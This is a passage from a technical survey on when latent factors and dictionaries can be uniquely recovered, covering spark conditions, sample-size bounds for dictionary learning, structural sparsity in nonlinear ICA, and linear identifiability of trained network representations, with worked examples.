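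There are two reasons not to rely on the figure of 384. The first is that the atoms of a trained network are not random draws, and training may well arrange them in patterns. If just three of the 4,096 atoms lay in one plane, the spark would fall to 3 or less, and some codes with only two active atoms would no longer be unique, though signals that involve none of these three atoms might still have unique codes. The second reason is noise. A spark of 769 rules out exact dependence among any 768 atoms, but some sets of atoms may be so close to dependent that δ is almost 1. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, warn that finding sparse codes is in general unstable under noise, but prove that recovery is stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

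Worst-case theorems can also guarantee recovery only for codes much sparser than those recovered in experiments. Candes and Tao proved that, for random Gaussian dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, linear programming recovers every code in which at most 0.023% of the entries are nonzero. In their experiments, it worked with up to about 17% nonzero entries. They called their bounds "overly pessimistic". Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers every sparse code, while an experiment tests only a sample.

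### Is the dictionary itself unique?

Suppose we receive many signals built from the red, green and blue arrows but don't know where the arrows point. If each signal has only one active colour, the signals lie on three lines through the origin. We want three atoms that can code every signal with a single nonzero entry. Multiples of one atom cover only one line, so each of the three lines must have its own atom. The data therefore determine the atoms up to order, length and sign.

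If every signal instead contains all three colours, with independent standard normal strengths, the signals form a round Gaussian cloud because the arrows are evenly spaced. As in factor analysis, rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so no amount of data is enough to determine the arrows' directions.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that when k = 1, one sample for each atom is enough to identify the dictionary, which in the example means one point on each line. The theorem assumes that the signals are 1-sparse. Three points can't test this assumption, because three atoms can code any three points in this way, wherever the points come from. We can test it only by collecting more points and checking whether they fall on the same three lines.

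When two atoms are active at a time, the signals lie on planes instead of lines. For example, a dictionary might have three atoms in three-dimensional space, called red, green and blue, that do not share a plane. Signals made of red and green fill one plane, and signals made of red and blue fill another. The two planes meet in a line, and the red atom must lie along it. We can find the other two atoms in the same way. When a larger number k of atoms is active, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, but the idea of intersecting them still applies.

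Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a general theorem of this kind. As Hillar and Sommer describe it, the dictionary must satisfy the spark condition and every code must have exactly k nonzero entries. The data must also contain at least k + 1 samples for every possible set of k atoms. Any k + 1 codes with the same support must span k dimensions, while any k + 1 codes with different supports must span k + 1 dimensions. These last conditions prevent accidental alignments that would hide which samples belong together. The total number of samples is

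N = (k + 1) C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. For 10 atoms and k = 2 there are 45 pairs, so 135 samples suffice.

Aharon and colleagues compared the true dictionary only with alternatives that met similar conditions, which a learned dictionary may not meet. Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction and proved that if the codes are random, the same number of samples is enough with probability one. Any dictionary of m atoms that gives every sample a k-sparse code must then be the original, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

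They also constructed a fixed collection of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. This takes k C(m, k)² samples, or 4,050 in the example with 10 atoms. The number comes from a counting argument. Each set of k atoms has k C(m, k) samples, and a rival dictionary could spread these over at most C(m, k) supports, so at least k of the samples must share a support in the rival dictionary. Those k samples span the subspace of the original k atoms, so the rival dictionary must contain k atoms that span the same subspace. This holds for every set of k atoms, and intersecting the subspaces gives the individual atoms.

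The atoms of a unique dictionary can still be hard to recognise. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of natural images to half as many numbers with a random matrix, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the entries of the learned codes with the original patches, the familiar edge patterns reappeared, so the codes were apparently much the same as those learned from the full images. This is evidence that two ways of learning from the same images agree, but it doesn't show that edges are the true components of a photograph.

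### Atoms that always occur together

The early theorems required every possible set of k atoms to appear in the data, which is unrealistic for most data sets. Some variety is essential, though. Suppose two atoms a and b are always active together. Every signal that contains them includes a part z₁a + z₂b, and

z₁a + z₂b = ½(z₁ + z₂)(a + b) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(a − b)

The atoms a + b and a − b also fit these signals exactly with only two active entries. For example, 3a + b has the code (3, 1) in the original atoms and (2, 1) in the new ones. Any other pair of vectors that spans the same plane would work as well, so we cannot identify the correct pair by collecting more samples of the same kind. If a and b always have the same strength, the single atom a + b gives a sparser code than the two true atoms, so a method that looks for the sparsest code will choose it instead.

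Occasional separation helps only the atom that appears alone. Suppose a sometimes occurs without b, but b never occurs without a, as might happen with features for "dog" and "spaniel". We can then add any multiple t of a to b and adjust the code to compensate:

z₁a + z₂b = (z₁ − tz₂)a + z₂(b + ta)

Signals that contain only a keep the same code, and signals that contain both a and b still need at most two nonzero entries. So a may be identifiable, but b is not. Hierarchical concepts in a language model could have this form.

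In a 2019 journal paper, Garfinkle and Hillar expressed the need for variety as an exact condition. Their singleton intersection property requires that, for each atom, all the sets of k atoms in the data that include it have only that atom in common. The property fails for atoms a and b if they always occur together, because every set that contains one also contains the other.

A small number of combinations can be enough to satisfy this condition. For example, 16 atoms can be arranged in a four-by-four grid, with each signal using the four atoms of one row or one column. Each atom is the only one that its row and column share, so these eight combinations, out of 1,820 possible sets of four, are enough to separate all 16 atoms. The theorem also requires each atom to belong to the same number of combinations, which is two here.

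Garfinkle and Hillar can also relax the spark condition so that it has to hold only for the atoms in each pair of combinations that occur in the data. A dictionary may therefore be identifiable even when some of the sparse codes it could produce are not unique, as long as the combinations that cause the ambiguity do not occur.

### Noise, surplus atoms and sample size

Real signals never match a sparse sum exactly, so Garfinkle and Hillar allow each sample an error of limited size. If a learned dictionary gives every sample a k-sparse code and reproduces Dz to within ε, each of its atoms lies within Cε of a true atom, after reordering and rescaling. The constant C depends on the dictionary and the codes, and in general it cannot be computed efficiently. The error must also be small enough to distinguish the atoms. For example, if two atoms of length one are perpendicular and each occurs only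 by itself, a single atom halfway between their tips would reproduce both to within about 0.71. With errors of that size, we could not tell whether the data contain one atom or two.

The result also covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters because an analyst rarely knows the true number of atoms. If each atom belongs to r of the combinations in the data, and the learned dictionary has q extra atoms, the theorem still guarantees recovery of at least m − (r − 1)q of the m true atoms, within certain limits on q. In the grid example r is 2, so a dictionary of 18 atoms would recover at least 14 of the 16 true ones, given enough samples. If atoms appear in many combinations, r is large, and even a few extra atoms can reduce the guaranteed number to zero.

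Another version of the theorem does not require the analyst to fix k in advance. It applies to the dictionary that reproduces the data with the fewest nonzero code entries in total. An SAE with an ℓ₁ penalty minimises the sum of absolute values instead. Garfinkle and Hillar leave open whether there are conditions under which this substitute would also find the right dictionary when the atoms are unknown. (How well practical algorithms find the dictionary is a separate question.)

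The number of samples is the main difficulty in applying these results to large models. Using combinations of neighbouring atoms arranged in a circle, Garfinkle and Hillar obtain a sufficient number of

N = m(k − 1) C(m, k) + m

For 10 atoms and k = 2, this is 460 samples. That is more than the 135 needed for random codes, because the theorem does not assume random codes, but far fewer than 4,050. All three formulas contain C(m, k), which grows very quickly with k. With 4,096 atoms and k = 2, random codes require about 25 million samples, which is feasible. With k = 32, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible sets of atoms, too many to collect even one sample of each.

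These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their theorems require. In simulations with small sets of combinations, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the number of samples that guarantees it. An SAE trained on a billion activations may therefore have enough data to determine its dictionary, but we cannot confirm this from these theorems.

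## Identifying factors from sparse effects on the observations (2021 onward)

The dictionary theorems assume linear mixing and codes with few nonzero entries. Another group of theorems allows nonlinear mixing and lets every factor be active all the time, but assumes that each factor affects only some of the observed variables.

### Anchor features

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, built this assumption into a variational autoencoder. In their sparse VAE, each observed variable xⱼ has its own mask wⱼ, like the genes in the earlier example, and the model is

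xⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ ⊙ z) + noise

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training favours masks with many zeros.

Their identifiability theorem requires at least two anchor features for each factor, which are observed variables that depend on that factor alone. A small example without noise shows why one may not be enough. Let x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ and x₃ = z₁ + z₂. The anchors are x₁ and x₂, but we could also treat x₁ and x₃ as the factors and write x₂ = x₃ − x₁. This model is just as sparse, and each of its factors also has an anchor. If we add x₄ = z₁³ and x₅ = z₂³, then x₁ and x₄ determine each other, as do x₂ and x₅, but no other single variable determines x₃. We can therefore identify the anchors from these pairs, and each anchor gives its factor up to a one-variable transformation.

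Many data sets have no anchors. For example, if every microphone in a room picks up at least two voices, no recording depends on only one voice.

### The structural sparsity theorem

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, replaced anchors with a weaker condition. They describe the mixing function by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, which gives the response of each observed variable to a small change in each factor. The support of the Jacobian, F, is the set of positions (i, j) at which this derivative is nonzero for at least one value of z. Write Fᵢ for the set of factors that affect xᵢ. Structural sparsity holds if, for every factor k, there is a group Cₖ of observed variables such that

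⋂ Fᵢ over all i in Cₖ = {k}

In other words, k is the only factor that affects every variable in the group. An anchor is such a group with only one variable. Three sensors that respond to factors {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} also meet the condition, although none is an anchor. The first and third sensors share only factor 1, the first and second share only factor 2, and the second and third share only factor 3. Equivalently, for any two factors j and k, some observed variable must depend on k and not on j.

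The theorem is about independent factors, with as many observed variables as factors. It compares the true mixing function f with a learned function f̂ that produces the same data from learned factors ẑ. By the chain rule, their Jacobians satisfy

J_f̂ = J_f T, where Tⱼₖ = ∂zⱼ/∂ẑₖ

Let F̂ be the support of the learned Jacobian. Zheng and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The function f is invertible, and both f and its inverse are smooth.
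2. For each observed variable xᵢ, there are as many points z as there are factors in Fᵢ, at which the rows (J_f)ᵢ span every vector supported on Fᵢ. There is also a single matrix with the same support as T that, when it multiplies each of these rows, gives a vector that is zero outside F̂ᵢ.
3. The learned Jacobian has no more nonzero positions than the true one, so |F̂| ≤ |F|.
4. The true mixing function is structurally sparse.

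Together these assumptions give permutation identifiability without any auxiliary variable.

The proof starts from assumption 2. Because the rows span every vector on Fᵢ, for each factor j in Fᵢ some weighted sum of the rows picks out j alone. So if xᵢ depends on zⱼ, and zⱼ depends on the learned factor ẑₖ, then xᵢ must depend on ẑₖ in the learned model. The matrix T is invertible, so we can pair each true factor with a different learned factor on which it depends. The learned support then contains a relabelled copy of the true support, and by assumption 3 it contains nothing else.

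If z₁ also depended on the learned factor paired with z₃, every observed variable that depends on z₁ would have to depend on z₃ as well. Structural sparsity rules this out, because some observed variable depends on z₁ but not on z₃. So each true factor depends only on the learned factor paired with it.

The argument does not assume that the factors are independent. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove a more general version and state that it does not require independence either, so it also covers dependent factors, such as the positions of the robot and the ball.

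### A test with three factors

The false solutions from Darmois's construction are a good test of the theorem. Zheng and colleagues do not report this test or the four-factor test below, but both take only short calculations.

For the three sensors that depend on factors {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the true Jacobian has six nonzero entries. In Darmois's false solution, x₁ depends only on u₁, x₂ depends on u₁ and u₂, and x₃ can depend on all three. Its Jacobian is triangular, so it also has at most six nonzero entries. The false solution therefore satisfies assumption 3, and assumptions 1 and 4 hold because they concern only the true model. But u₁, like x₁, mixes two factors.

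Only assumption 2 excludes the triangular model. In that model, x₁ depends on u₁ alone, so assumption 2 would require both z₁ and z₂ to depend on u₁ alone, which is impossible because one number cannot determine two independent factors.

The Gaussian case shows what goes wrong. Let the factors be independent standard normal variables, with x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂ + z₃ and x₃ = z₁ + z₃. The following model gives exactly the same distribution, in which each sensor has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1:

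x₁ = 1.41u₁
x₂ = 0.71u₁ + 1.22u₂
x₃ = 0.71u₁ + 0.41u₂ + 1.15u₃

In terms of the new factors, z₁ = 0.71u₁ − 0.41u₂ + 0.58u₃ and z₂ = 0.71u₁ + 0.41u₂ − 0.58u₃. Adding them to get x₁ cancels the terms in u₂ and u₃, which creates two zeros in the learned matrix. Assumption 2 forbids such cancellations. The false factors would have an MCC of only 0.70.

The true matrix and the triangular one both have six nonzero entries, and no matrix with fewer fits this distribution, so minimising the number of nonzero entries does not distinguish between them. Researchers usually minimise the sum of absolute values instead, which here favours the triangular matrix. With all factors at variance one, the sum is 6 for the true matrix and 5.62 for the triangular one.

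Zheng and colleagues give a separate proposition for linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, which linear ICA cannot separate. They argue that any rotation of a structurally sparse mixing matrix is less sparse than the original. But in this example, the triangular matrix is a rotation of the true one and equally sparse. The proposition still holds because it includes its own version of assumption 2.

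### Four factors in a ring

With four factors in a ring, sensors depend on {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. This pattern is also structurally sparse. The true model has eight nonzero entries and the triangular one has up to ten, so counting can now tell them apart. For example, with standard normal factors let

x₁ = z₁ + z₂
x₂ = z₂ + z₃
x₃ = z₃ + z₄
x₄ = z₄ + 2z₁

The triangular model has nine nonzero entries, whichever order we put the sensors in. (It has one fewer than ten because some pairs of sensors share no factor.) But another false model remains:

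x₁ = 1.11u₁ + 0.88u₂
x₂ = 1.14u₂ + 0.84u₃
x₃ = 1.20u₃ + 0.76u₄
x₄ = 1.32u₄ + 1.80u₁

These coefficients are rounded from an exact solution that has the same variances and covariances as the true model, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. Its zeros are also in the same places. Yet each true factor depends on all four new factors, and the MCC is about 0.65. Again, only assumption 2 excludes the false model.

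This problem can also occur with nonlinear mixing. For example, each factor could first pass through its own nonlinear function that makes it Gaussian, and the sensors could then add the results as above. The derivatives would vary from point to point, as the first part of assumption 2 requires, but the same false model would still fit.

Zheng and colleagues describe assumption 2 as a way to avoid ill-posed cases, and expect it to hold almost always with enough data. The two tests suggest that it excludes much more than ill-posed cases. It relates the learned model to the unknown true one, so nobody can check it from the data. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently sparse learned model without hidden cancellations is correct, but not that the sparsest model is free of them.

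A stricter condition on the true model can remove the need for this assumption. For Gaussian factors, Zheng and colleagues also have a theorem that allows more observed variables than factors. It requires that for every set of two or more factors and every factor k in the set,

(variables the set affects) − (variables that could cancel) > (variables that factor k affects)

The middle term is the rank of the part of the matrix where factors overlap. Suppose two factors each affect four variables and share two of them, so that together they affect six. A mixture of the two can cancel at most one shared variable, unless the coefficients happen to match, so it affects at least five, which is more than either factor affects alone. Mixing the factors therefore makes the matrix denser. The three-sensor pattern fails this stricter condition. Two of its factors together affect three sensors, and a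 mixture could cancel one of them, leaving two, which is as many as each factor affects alone.

### Experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the nonlinear theorem on artificial data in which a small network computed each observed variable from its own small set of factors. They drew 10,000 samples from independent Gaussian factors and trained an invertible network to maximise the likelihood of the data, minus a penalty on the absolute values of a Jacobian's entries. This set-up had the highest average MCC of the four they compared over ten random seeds. Its score stayed stable as they increased the number of factors, while the unrestricted baseline's score fell.

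These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the researchers generated different data for each set-up. The baseline had to recover factors from a dense mixing function, which may have been harder for other reasons. The paper's objective also does not match its theorem. The theorem counts the nonzero entries of the learned mixing function, whereas the objective penalises the Jacobian of that function's inverse, so the two can favour different models. In the three-sensor example, the inverse of the true matrix has nine nonzero entries and the inverse of the triangular matrix has six.

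They also trained the network on 25,000 images of triangles that varied in rotation, width, height and grey level. Each of four learned factors appeared to control one of these properties. But the researchers judged this by eye, and the main theorem does not apply to these images because they have far more pixels than factors.

### More observed variables, and factors that affect everything

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) removed the requirement that the number of observed variables equal the number of factors. It still requires structural sparsity, a learned Jacobian no denser than the true one, and the assumption that excludes hidden cancellations. Under these conditions, every factor can be recovered up to order and a one-variable transformation.

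Extra observed variables make structural sparsity easier to satisfy. Zheng and Zhang generated random patterns in which each factor had a 50% chance of affecting each observed variable. As they added observed variables, the share of patterns that satisfied the condition approached 100%. A short calculation shows the same trend. An ordered pair of factors (k, j) fails the condition if no observed variable depends on k but not j, which has probability 0.75^n for n observed variables. With ten factors and ten observed variables, about five of the 90 ordered pairs fail on average. With 40 observed variables, the average falls below 0.001.

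Additional variables can also break the ties described above. Suppose we add three sensors to the earlier example:

x₄ = z₁ + 2z₂
x₅ = z₂ + 2z₃
x₆ = z₁ + 2z₃

The true matrix now has 12 nonzero entries. In the triangular model, each new sensor depends on all three false factors, so that model's matrix has 15.

Zheng and Zhang also allow some factors to violate structural sparsity, as when one loud speaker reaches every microphone in a room. They divide the factors into two groups. Factors in the first group are independent of each other and must satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. Factors in the second group may affect every observed variable and depend on one another in any way, but their distribution must change with an observed auxiliary variable, such as the recording session.

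If the second group has d factors, d + 1 sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable are enough to separate the two groups, given a further condition on how the distribution changes. Each factor in the first group is then identifiable individually, but the second group is identifiable only as a block. If the factors in the second group are also independent given the auxiliary variable, 2d + 1 suitable values are enough to identify each of them too. With ten factors, two of which affect every observed variable, five recording sessions are then enough, whereas many earlier theorems would require 21. Without an auxiliary variable, these results do not guarantee identifiability for any of the factors if even one violates the sparsity condition.

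If we drop structural sparsity but keep the other three assumptions, the proof of the original theorem still implies a weaker result. A true factor zⱼ can depend on the partner of zₖ only if zₖ affects every observed variable that zⱼ affects. Suppose the brightness of the lighting affects every pixel in a photograph, and the colour of a ball affects only some of them. The learned brightness then depends on brightness alone, but the learned colour may be a mixture of colour and brightness. So we know in advance which factors might remain mixed. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) pursues guarantees of this kind for sets of factors. They separate one set, such as the factors that two groups of observed variables share, from another, even where single factors remain mixed.

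### Combining sparse mixing with changing environments

In theorems that use auxiliary variables, each comparison between two environments gives one linear equation, as it does in time-contrastive learning. Many of these theorems have 2n unknowns for n factors, so they require 2n + 1 environments.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation*, use zeros in the mixing function to reduce the number of unknowns. If a factor does not affect an observed variable, then within one environment a change in that variable gives no information about the factor, and the corresponding terms drop out of the equations. They assume that the factors are independent within each environment, that their distributions are smooth and change enough between environments, and that the learned mixing function has as few connections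 as possible.

Which factors can be recovered individually depends on how their effects on the observed variables overlap. If exactly *a* factors affect one group of observed variables but not a second, separate group, then 2*a* + 1 suitable environments are enough to identify each of those factors individually. With fewer environments, they are identifiable only as a block. If there are enough environments for the largest such set, all the factors can be recovered individually. With ten factors and a largest set of three, the requirement falls from 21 environments to seven. If every factor affects every observed variable, the requirement goes back to 21.

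This makes the two assumptions partly interchangeable. A biologist with data from only a few laboratories could compensate by assuming a sparser mixing function, provided the true function is that sparse.

### The sparsity gap

Matthes and colleagues confront the cancellation problem directly. At each point z, they look at the Jacobian as a dictionary whose columns are the effects of small changes in the factors. They then ask how many nonzero entries it would have if we described the same small changes with different, mixed factors. Their condition, which they call Type S independence, is

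ρ⁺(z) < ρ⁻(z)

where ρ⁺ is the smallest number of nonzero entries when the description keeps the true factors separate, and ρ⁻ is the smallest number when it mixes them. The second number allows for every possible cancellation.

Suppose two objects each affect ten pixels and share three of them. The Jacobian has 20 nonzero entries. A mixture of the two factors affects at least 14 pixels, even if all three shared ones cancel, so replacing one factor with the mixture raises the total to at least 24. If the objects shared six pixels, the mixture could affect as few as eight, and the total could fall to 18. For factors described by a single number, Matthes and colleagues conclude that the gap between the original total and the higher mixed total exists as long as each factor shares fewer than half of its affected variables with the others.

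If both the true and the learned model have this gap, and no factor splits into smaller independent parts, the factors are identifiable up to order and an invertible transformation of each. A factor may consist of several numbers, such as all the properties of one object, which are then identified as a block. The result requires neither independent factors nor auxiliary variables. The basic guarantee holds near each point, but a separate theorem extends it to the whole space when, for example, the factors range over a convex region and the learned decoder is sufficiently regular.

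The condition has a price that becomes clear when there are only as many observed variables as factors. We can then treat the observed variables themselves as the factors, and the Jacobian becomes an identity matrix, with a single nonzero entry in each row. No model can be sparser. So for factors described by single numbers, the gap cannot exist unless each factor already affects exactly one observed variable. In the three-sensor example, this trivial model has three nonzero entries against six for the true one. (It passed unnoticed in the earlier test because its factors are not independent.)

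Matthes and colleagues also consider the sparsity gap intractable to optimise, because it would require searching over all possible mixtures at every point. They instead tried penalising the dependence of any observed variable on more than one factor, and tested this on artificial data with two, three or five blocks of factors. It worked well when the blocks affected nearly separate sets of variables. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to end in a poor solution.

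### Do pixels and words depend on few factors?

The obvious objection to all these theorems is that real observations depend on many things at once. The colour of a single pixel can depend on the lighting, the camera, and the position, shape and material of several objects. Zheng and colleagues concede that their condition can fail, for example when a film crew recording animals in a safari park puts all its microphones in one small area, so that nearly every animal is audible in every recording. They add that a simple process need not be sparse, since countless rays of sunlight fall on each shadow in much the same way.

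Zheng and Zhang reply that an image may have millions of pixels but only about a dozen factors. Each factor needs only a small group of pixels that have no other factor in common, even if most pixels depend on many factors. They also suggest that researchers could sometimes choose measurements that satisfy the condition, as the film crew could by spreading out its microphones.

The argument from large numbers works when the pattern of effects is close to random, which it is not in images. A factor's support includes every pixel it affects for at least one value of z. If a ball can appear anywhere in a picture, its position and its colour both have every pixel in their support, so adding more pixels would not help tell the two factors apart.

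Matthes and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by considering which pixels a factor affects at each point, so the set of affected pixels moves with the ball. Two objects in different places then affect different pixels. The theorem that generalises structural sparsity also allows some overlap from shadows, reflections and partial occlusion, provided that, for any property of one object and any property of the other, each affects at least one pixel that the other does not. This condition fails, for instance, if one object is visible only as a reflection in another.

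Separating objects is easier than separating the properties of one object. If a ball has a uniform colour, a small movement changes only the pixels around its edge, while a small change of colour affects all of its pixels. The pixels that respond to position are a subset of those that respond to colour, so we can recover the ball's position and colour only together, as a block.

Text fits the assumptions less well. The choice of a word can depend on topic, grammar and tone at once. Words are also discrete, so the derivative of a word with respect to a factor is undefined, and the theorems could apply only to a continuous description of the text.

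Structural sparsity also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Multiplying the observations by a random invertible matrix loses no information and doesn't change the factors, but it removes structural sparsity because nearly every new coordinate depends on every factor. A sparse code stays sparse under this operation, because the matrix changes the dictionary atoms but not the codes.

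## From factors in the data to directions inside a trained network (2021 onward)

The theorems so far concern models that researchers design to make their factors identifiable. Most networks in use are ordinary classifiers and language models, whose training objectives don't refer to latent factors. Under suitable assumptions, though, learning to predict labels or words still forces a network's last hidden layer to be a linear function of the factors that determine the labels. Researchers can then use sparsity to identify the individual factors.

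### Networks that make the same predictions

A classifier turns an input x into a vector h(x), its last hidden layer, and gives each label y the score u_y · h(x), where u_y is a vector of learned weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · h(x))

A language model does the same, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the labels. Suppose a second network, with hidden layer h′ and weights u′, gives exactly the same probabilities. If we compare label y with a reference label 0 and take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the denominators cancel:

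(u_y − u₀) · h(x) = (u′_y − u′₀) · h′(x)

If h has D entries and D of the differences u_y − u₀ are linearly independent, we can solve these equations for h:

h(x) = L h′(x)

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021) that the matrix L is the same for every input. This is a statistical result about agreement between networks, and it holds whether or not either network represents the world accurately.

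The proof requires exactly equal probabilities, which real training runs never reach. Nelson and colleagues cite Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), who showed that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, does not guarantee similar hidden layers. Other measures of distance do guarantee this similarity.

To get from agreement to truth, we can put the world in the place of the second network. Suppose the labels really depend on the latent factors z through

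p(y | z) = softmax(W*z)

where W* is a fixed matrix with one row w_y for each label. A network that predicts these probabilities perfectly satisfies (u_y − u₀) · h = (w_y − w₀) · z, so the part of h that affects its predictions is linear in the true factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), for factors that lie on a sphere. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that the result may help explain why networks with different training objectives develop similar representations. They also acknowledge that most theory of this kind assumes infinite data and fully converged training.

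The result depends heavily on the assumption about the labels. Suppose an object has position p, measured from the centre of the picture, and the log odds of the label "central" over "peripheral" are 1 − p². The network's scores then have to be linear in p², but the network need not represent p itself. The theorem recovers whatever quantities the log odds depend on linearly, and these may not be what a person would call factors.

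Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a related theorem that needs no labels. They study a method that trains a network to give similar codes to two views of the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the distribution of codes Gaussian. If the factors are independent Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9 between views, a linear feature keeps that correlation, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. The best code is therefore a rotation or reflection of the factors. The paper also proves a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, an unchanging distribution and additive noise between views, only Gaussian factors give this guarantee. But a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction has no preferred axes, so where this theorem applies, sparsity cannot identify the individual factors.

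### Earlier layers

These results cover only the last hidden layer, because the scores are linear in it. Nelson and colleagues extend them to earlier layers. Write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the layer of interest and g does the rest. If two networks have identical outputs and g′ is invertible on those outputs, then

f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x)))

Suppose g and g′ change the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The map from f to f′ then nearly preserves distances, and such a map must be close to a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotation, reflection and translation. For smooth g and a convex set of hidden vectors, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two layers agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

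ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the set of hidden vectors and c_D depends only on the number of dimensions D.

Nelson and colleagues give a large constant, c₃ ≈ 18.8. In three dimensions, a distortion of 1% therefore allows an error of 2.7 times the diameter, which is too large to guarantee anything. To bring the error below a tenth of the diameter, g would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014%. Since c_D never decreases as D grows, the bound is no tighter for a layer with hundreds of dimensions. The formula shows that exact preservation of distances implies exact agreement, but it guarantees little for networks that preserve distances only approximately.

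The application to language models also has a gap. The theorem requires identical outputs. Nelson and colleagues treat the last hidden layer as the output of g, but two language models agree on that layer only up to a linear map, which may stretch some directions. The predicted log-probabilities do agree exactly, but using them instead would make the final weights part of g, and these would have to preserve distances too.

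Nelson and colleagues use linear ICA to resolve the remaining rotation. They prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map and a small error, rescaling each to remove correlations and running ICA makes them agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, again with a small error. This doesn't require the factors to be independent, as long as the ICA objective has a clear optimum. To conclude that the coordinates are the true factors, they need to assume independent, non-Gaussian factors, a mixing function that nearly preserves distances, and perfect reconstruction of the data.

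Their experiments are better evidence for the general picture than the formula is. They trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. The less it distorted them, the more closely the two codes agreed after a rigid motion, even when reconstruction was poor. They also compared independently trained copies of larger networks, measuring the average mismatch as a share of the largest distance between any two hidden vectors. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 after matching individual coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid motion and 0.131 after the best linear map. These figures come from the last hidden layer and from training data, so they test the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, not the one about earlier layers. That theorem predicts exact agreement, but even after the best linear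 map the mismatch was 13% of the largest distance.

ICA, applied to each network separately, achieved 25% of the improvement from the best rigid motion for Pythia, 40% for an image classifier, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image. On four image data sets with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average score for modularity (how far each coordinate depends on only one factor) from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method in the comparison scored 0.59, though it scored higher than ICA on the one data set of real photographs. Nelson and colleagues used labels to help choose the training settings, so these are best-case scores.

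They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, hoping to separate biological effects from differences between laboratory plates. Classifiers became slightly better at detecting a disrupted gene on new plates. For the gene MTOR, the score (where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.690 to 0.705, while a random rotation lowered it to 0.679. This suggests that the ICA axes are more useful than arbitrary ones.

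ICA can return at most as many components as the layer has dimensions, so it cannot recover all of a network's features if the network stores more than that.

### Using sparsity to find the axes

After the linear step, the learned code is the factors multiplied by an unknown matrix. We can recover the individual factors if some property of them is sparse in the right coordinates and becomes denser when the factors are mixed.

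Sparsity can be imposed on the weights that each task puts on the representation. Suppose several tasks share a representation of position p and colour c, and one task depends only on p while another depends only on c. With the code (p, c), each task has one nonzero weight, for a total of two. With the mixed code (2p + c, p + 2c), each task needs both coordinates, for a total of four. In *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023), Lachapelle and colleagues proved that if the tasks are varied enough, the representation with the sparsest task weights separates the factors.

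The variety matters for the same reason as in structural sparsity, except that tasks take the place of observed variables. If every task that uses colour also uses position, the learned representation can still mix the two.

The zeros can also be in the factors themselves. In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider observations in which some factors are missing, as when the ball is out of the frame. Such a frame has a zero for the ball's position in the true coordinates, but generally has no zeros in mixed coordinates. This is close to the dictionary problem, except that there are no more atoms than dimensions, so the dictionary determines each observation's code.

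Many factors are never absent, however. Every sentence has some tone and some level of formality. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, therefore look at pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts. If h(z) = Az, the difference between the hidden vectors of a pair is

h(z̃) − h(z) = A(z̃ − z)

The vector z̃ − z is sparse even if z is not, so we can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The pairs must again vary in which factors change, because if tone and formality always change together, the autoencoder cannot separate their directions.

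This is simplest when the matrix A is invertible, with no more factors than dimensions. *From Superposition to Sparse Codes* (Klindt and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same two steps for superposition, where there are more factors than dimensions: training makes the representation linear in the factors, and sparse coding then extracts them. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) works out when this can succeed.

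### How many dimensions the labels need

Zhou and Klindt start from the softmax model of the labels and allow the observation x to be any continuous, invertible function of n latent factors. Adding the same vector to every row of W* changes no probability, so they first subtract the average row from each row. The rank of the resulting matrix, n′, is the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels. It is at most n and less than the number of labels. With three labels, for example, n′ is at most two, however many factors there are.
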